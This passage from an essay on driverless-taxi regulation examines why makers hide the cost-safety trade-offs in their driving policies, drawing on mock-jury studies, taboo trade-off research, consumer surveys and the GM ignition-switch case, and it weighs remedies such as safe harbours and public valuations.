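| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, like the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

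Most people wanted to punish the company whatever it had done, but they punished it more heavily if it had calculated the trade-off. The company that followed the regulator's own practice received the heaviest punishment. Viscusi suspects that the company's $3 million figure acted as an anchor, which jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company care more about safety.

A planner with a cost function does a small cost-benefit analysis many times a second, and a good log preserves it. That record is awkward for a company that fears how a jury would react to it. A learned policy may leave no such record, even if it passes cyclists just as closely. Fear of juries could therefore push a company towards systems whose trade-offs it doesn't know, which is worse for everyone else than a company that knows its trade-offs and keeps them secret.

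The participants imagined a trial and decided alone. In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts the finding but disputes Viscusi's explanation that it comes from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Everyone in the experiment knew the outcome, so hindsight alone can't explain why the versions differed. Jurors may instead object to this way of reasoning about lives, in which case more careful arithmetic wouldn't help. MacCoun also warns that such simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials.

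Later experiments tested whether people call conduct negligent when the missing precaution would have cost more than it was worth. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) found in four experiments that judgments depended on what other people do and never on whether the precaution was worth its cost. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), with five new experiments and 1,046 people, found some effect of cost. In one case, a cricket ball flew into a park and injured someone, and safety netting would have cost either $4 or $14,400. Participants rated an individual who had not installed the netting 7.0 out of 8 for negligence at the lower cost and 6.2 at the higher cost. When the defendant was a company, the cost made no significant difference, though Jaeger allows that this could be due to chance. Even when the netting cost $14,400 and the expected cost of injuries was only $6,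 69% of participants found the individual negligent.

These experiments make Viscusi's result more believable because they show that being right about costs gives a company little protection. They don't replicate it, since they didn't measure punitive damages or vary whether anyone had carried out an analysis.

The Malibu verdict supports this fear less than it seems to. General Motors had valued a life at about $200,000. Viscusi calculates that at $7 million, the value economists typically used around the time of the trial, moving the tank would have been worth $77 a car, about nine times its cost. The jury therefore punished a decision that was bad by economists' own standard, though its reasoning may have been poor. The fear is also largely American, because judges decide most negligence claims in other countries. Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the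 Courts* that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the mock jurors.

### Outrage at the weighing itself

The jurors may have been offended by what psychologists call a taboo trade-off, which sets something a community treats as beyond price, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In a tragic trade-off, both things are treated as beyond price. For *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 228 people to judge Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought, then measured participants' outrage on a scale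 from 1 to 7.

In the taboo version, outrage was 5.71 when Robert thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. It was 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once, but 3.43 when he saved him after long thought, so people held the deliberation against Robert even when he did what they wanted. When he instead had to choose which of two boys would get the one liver, long thought reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18.

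A maker that publishes a careful study of how many seconds saved justify a riskier pass could therefore cause more anger than one that never considers the question. But Robert's choice meant near-certain death for a named child, while the taxi adds a small risk for people nobody can identify in advance. Every speed limit involves a similar trade between time and risk, and few people find that obscene. People also differ in what they consider taboo. Another of the team's experiments presented student political activists with proposals to buy and sell things like votes and body organs, which outraged socialists, liberals and conservatives but hardly bothered libertarians.

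How a company presents the choice also matters. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. Viscusi's sequel fits this finding, since the most lenient mock jurors had read that the company chose other design changes that "might save more lives at less cost", which sets lives against lives. The taxi's maker could likewise argue that a long queue behind a cyclist tempts other drivers into dangerous overtaking. That would be a fair point if the maker had evidence, but it might reassure people just as well without any, so an authority should ask for the figures.

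Showing the rejected option may also reduce anger. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules influenced people's approval of a harmful decision when they judged it alone, but that total harm mattered when they judged both options together. Bartels studied moral dilemmas in general, but if the result holds for traffic, saying "crossing adds this much risk and waiting adds this much time" should provoke less anger than saying only that the company puts a price on risk.

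### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

A maker might also lose customers by promising to protect people outside the car. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans, with 1,928 participants in total, about cars that could save pedestrians by sacrificing their own passengers. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 people, average approval of the sacrifice was only 23% when it would save one pedestrian.

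Approving of such a car didn't make people want to buy one. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with another person, such as a family member, and rated on a scale up to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median was 59 for a car free of government rules on the matter and 21 for one legally required to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

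Silence about its trade-offs looks safest to a company because putting passengers first angers the public, while putting pedestrians first may reduce sales. Later experiments found similar self-interest in people who imagined themselves as the pedestrian, so the conflict isn't limited to car buyers.

But these answers are poor evidence about the taxi. The surveys asked about certain death, while a taxi passenger usually loses only a minute. Someone hailing a taxi also isn't choosing a car for the family, and may care more about the price and the wait. Bonnefon and colleagues describe the gap in their sixth survey as public feeling at the start of a new issue, which may not last. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) found an aversion to AI when they asked people directly about cars making ethical decisions, but found none when they used an indirect method. The direct answers apparently reflected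 what people thought society preferred as well as what they wanted themselves.

### Rivals and opportunists

Companies also claim that their driving policies are trade secrets. In January 2022, Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to stop it from releasing parts of the company's permit application, including details of how its cars handle certain conditions. A judge sided with Waymo the next month, at least for the time being.

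Source code, training data and the methods behind a risk estimate are expensive to develop, and a rival could profit from them. The case for secrecy is much weaker for behaviour that anyone can observe. A competitor who took enough rides behind cyclists could learn that the taxi crosses the solid line when it continues for more than about 210 m. The weights of 1, 5 and 20 points would be of little use to a competitor without the formulas they multiply. A maker could therefore publish the threshold and the weights and give the risk formula only to the authority.

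The worry about opportunists is that people who know a car always gives way can step out or cut in ahead of it at no risk to themselves. This is plausible, but people can find a car's weaknesses without a disclosure. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Waymo's cars also became known for politeness there without any disclosure.

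Whether publication makes things worse depends on which details are published. A driver who knew the exact gap at which the taxi brakes for a merging car could use it to cut in every day. A cyclist could hardly exploit the 210 m threshold, and might ride more calmly knowing it. Researchers could test the worry cheaply in a simulator by telling half the participants how the car gives way and comparing how often each group cuts in.

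### What silence protected at General Motors

All these fears can be real and still help conceal bad decisions. General Motors kept a defective ignition switch secret from NHTSA for at least seven years. The company itself documented at least 13 deaths linked to the switch. It settled some claims on confidential terms and told staff to avoid the word "defect". At safety meetings, managers gave what became known as the "GM nod", agreeing that something should be done while knowing that nobody would do it.

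Viscusi found no sign of any study weighing cost against safety in the 315-page report that General Motors commissioned on the affair. He infers from this absence that the company had probably learned from the earlier verdicts not to put such studies in writing. A company might also avoid doing the analysis because it expects to dislike the result.

Silence was cheap, too. NHTSA fined General Motors $35 million, the legal maximum at the time. Viscusi argues that a penalty should reflect the chance of getting away with it:

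penalty = value of the harm ÷ probability of detection

At $9.1 million for each of the 13 deaths, the harm comes to about $118 million. If the company had a one in ten chance of being caught, the right penalty would have been $1.18 billion, more than 30 times the actual fine. Companies that sold leaking breast implants took a similar risk by settling claims confidentially without telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Withholding information can also hurt a company. Cruise's incomplete account of its San Francisco crash contributed to the loss of most of its management.

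So legal protection for honest analysis makes sense only if penalties for concealment also increase. Otherwise, a company would still do best by not analyzing its trade-offs.

### Making disclosure safer

Viscusi proposes a safe harbour, a rule that would shield a company if its analysis followed the government's methods and used the government's value for a life. The company could show the analysis to the court in its defence, but the injured person could not introduce it separately. The company would lose this protection if it left out a safety feature that its analysis had favoured. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the Department of Transportation, which could review and approve them.

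Aviation has a narrower form of protection. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. NASA has received about two million reports and publishes a searchable selection without names. But the scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and it doesn't protect people from lawsuits by those they injure. Viscusi's version would deprive an injured cyclist of evidence. A fairer rule might protect only analyses that the maker filed before the crash, and only if the car then behaved as described.

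Confidential filing with a public summary would also answer most of the trade-secret objection, provided the summary states how much it leaves out. Until 2019, the FDA let makers of some medical devices report malfunctions to a database that the public couldn't see. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports about surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public database would have been badly misled. The taxi's public summary should therefore include the exceptions and the number of close passes, even if only the authority sees the formulas.

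Independent auditors could check a maker's statement without publishing it, but a company can deceive its auditors, as has happened in medicine. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French firm that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, and European law now requires some unannounced visits. An auditor of driverless taxis would likewise need to choose the test roads without telling the maker and confirm that the software under test is the version in the cars.

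The last remedy is for a public body to set the priorities, so that no company has to defend its own. The US Department of Transportation already publishes a value for preventing one expected death, which was $9.1 million in 2015, and uses this kind of value to decide whether rules on things like tyre-pressure monitors are worthwhile. If it also valued a passenger's time at $18 an hour, an invented figure, the minute that the taxi saves by crossing the line would be worth 30 cents. Ignoring injuries and the time of drivers behind, crossing would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a death by less than about 1 in 30 million (30 cents divided by $9.1 million).

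This would give every maker the same test, but the test would be controversial. The $9.1 million figure comes from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, whereas people in oncoming cars are not paid for the risk and do not choose it. Viscusi notes that some workers' choices imply a figure of $20 million or more, which would tighten the limit to about 1 in 67 million.

A public number also won't protect companies unless a law makes compliance a defence, since the mock jurors gave their highest award against the company that had used the regulator's figure. Jaeger's earlier finding suggests that a common standard might help in another way, because jurors who look to what others do would see every taxi waiting behind cyclists for about the same time.

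The public body would then face the anger that companies now avoid, and officials don't want it either. Viscusi observes that safety agencies generally promise to make food, drugs, cars and planes "safe". A food agency could more accurately say that it hopes to keep deaths from food-related illness below 3,000 a year.
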